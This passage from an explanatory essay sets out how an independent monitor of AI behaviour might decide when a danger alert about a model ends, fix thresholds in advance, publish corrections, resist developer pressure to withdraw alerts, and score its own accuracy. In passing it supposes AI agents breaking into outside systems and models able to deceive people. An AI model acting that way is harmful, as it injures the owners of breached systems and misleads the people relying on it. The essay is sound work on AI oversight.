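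The message gives readers a different cause for the lost backups, as in the warehouse experiment. It also avoids giving an all-clear without evidence, because the retraction leaves customers knowing only what they knew before March 3. If Aldermoor had made every check its rules required, the alert would have been an honest false alarm, and the message should state that instead.

### When an AI danger is over

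The end of an AI danger is harder to see than the end of a flood, because it depends on what the developer has done with the model. Some obvious signs that the danger is over are misleading.

| Situation | What would end the danger | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The developer patches the model | The monitor's own retest meets a limit set in advance, and every affected customer has the patch | The developer's word that it has fixed the problem |
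| The developer replaces the model | Nobody can still run the old version, and the new one passes the same tests | A new version number |
| The developer has released the weights | Owners have protected the systems at risk, whoever runs the model | Removing the download page |
| Agents have broken into outside systems | Victims have closed the route in and replaced exposed passwords, and the developer has searched all its logs | Switching off the agents |

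Suppose the alert described a behavior that occurred in 5% of runs, and the developer then patched the model. The monitor might promise to lower the alert once it is 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 independent runs without the behavior. Some of the tests should be new to the developer.

When a developer replaces a model, the monitor should end the alert about the old model only when its last copy goes out of use. Large customers and cloud companies often keep old versions running for months after the developer announces a successor. The new model may have the same problem if the developer trained it in much the same way, so the monitor should test it before deciding whether it does.

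Models with open weights are the hardest case because people who have downloaded one can keep running it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, whatever the developer does next. If such a model can attack a certain kind of industrial controller, that danger ends when owners have patched the controllers, but the danger from a general ability to deceive people may never end. The monitor can still let the public alert expire once people have taken the urgent precautions, but it should say that the danger remains and keep a permanent entry in its register.

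An alert about a break-in should stay open until a thorough search is complete. Anthropic's first search in July 2026 missed an incident from January, so a monitor that closed its alert on July 30 would have had to reopen it in August.

### Rules to fix before the first alert

In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), Jordan's commission recommended setting probability thresholds for earthquake alert levels in advance. A monitor of AI behavior needs such thresholds for both issuing and lowering an alert, along with four other rules.

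Each alert could have an expiry date, such as 14 days for a watch and 30 for a warning, and the monitor would have to publish a fresh reason to renew it. This would help prevent the problem with the US color-coded terrorism alerts, whose level nobody dared to lower. When an alert expires, the monitor should say whether the danger has ended, the evidence has weakened or the question is still open. Otherwise readers may assume the danger has ended.

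An alert should state which test results or repairs would lead the monitor to lower it. The developer then knows what to do, and the monitor can't quietly add requirements later.

Every correction should go through the same channels as the alert, to everyone who received it, and with equal prominence. The monitor should write templates for corrections beforehand. Two people should approve a retraction, since a mistaken one could remove protection that customers need. One person should be able to announce immediately that the monitor is checking an alert, because even that would have helped at 8:09 during Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert.

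The monitor should publish a list of every alert with its date, the danger it described, its stated probability and what reviewers later found. Even official alert systems have lacked this kind of record. Congress passed a law telling the FCC to let governments report false phone alerts, and the agency adopted an order to do so in June 2021, more than three years after Hawaii's false missile alert.

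The record should rate the decision to issue an alert separately from the outcome. The alerts about asteroid 2024 YR4 and a missile headed for Hawaii would both count as false alarms, but astronomers had followed a sound rule, while Hawaii's agency had none to follow. A monitor with many false alarms issued under a sound rule may only need to explain its threshold better, but even one issued without such a rule should make it change its procedures.

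### Pressure to withdraw, and outcomes nobody sees

A developer has strong reasons to want an alert withdrawn. The developer may threaten to sue, stop cooperating on future tests, or offer private evidence that it has solved the problem. A monitor that depends on the developer for access could give in and describe the change as a routine lowering of the alert level.

Publishing each request to withdraw an alert, along with the monitor's answer, would make this harder. If the monitor isn't allowed to describe the evidence for lowering an alert, it could also refuse to lower it. But sometimes the developer will be right that an alert is false, and it can lose customers every day the alert stays up. The developer should be able to get an answer within a few days from someone at the monitor who didn't work on the alert, and to appeal to an outside reviewer if it disagrees.

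Many AI alerts will never be confirmed or refuted, because the developer may delete the model or customers may take precautions that prevent the harm. Suppose a monitor has issued 20 alerts, of which reviewers have found 8 true and 5 false, with 7 unresolved. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were true, could be anything from 40%, if all 7 were false, to 75%, if all 7 were true. Leaving out the unresolved alerts gives 62%, but that assumes they resemble the others. The monitor should publish the range and let someone else classify the outcomes, because its staff would be tempted to count every repaired model as a danger averted.

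Misses are even harder to count, since a danger that nobody noticed doesn't appear in any record. The monitor can at least check each incident that becomes public and report whether it had relevant evidence beforehand. For example, it should list the attack on Hugging Face as a miss and note that most of the early signs were inside OpenAI.

A public record could also make a monitor too cautious. If journalists quote only the share of its alerts that were correct, the monitor can raise that figure by issuing alerts only when it is nearly certain. Publishing misses alongside false alarms weakens this incentive but probably doesn't remove it, because developers will complain about every false alarm, while people harmed by a miss may never know that a warning was possible.
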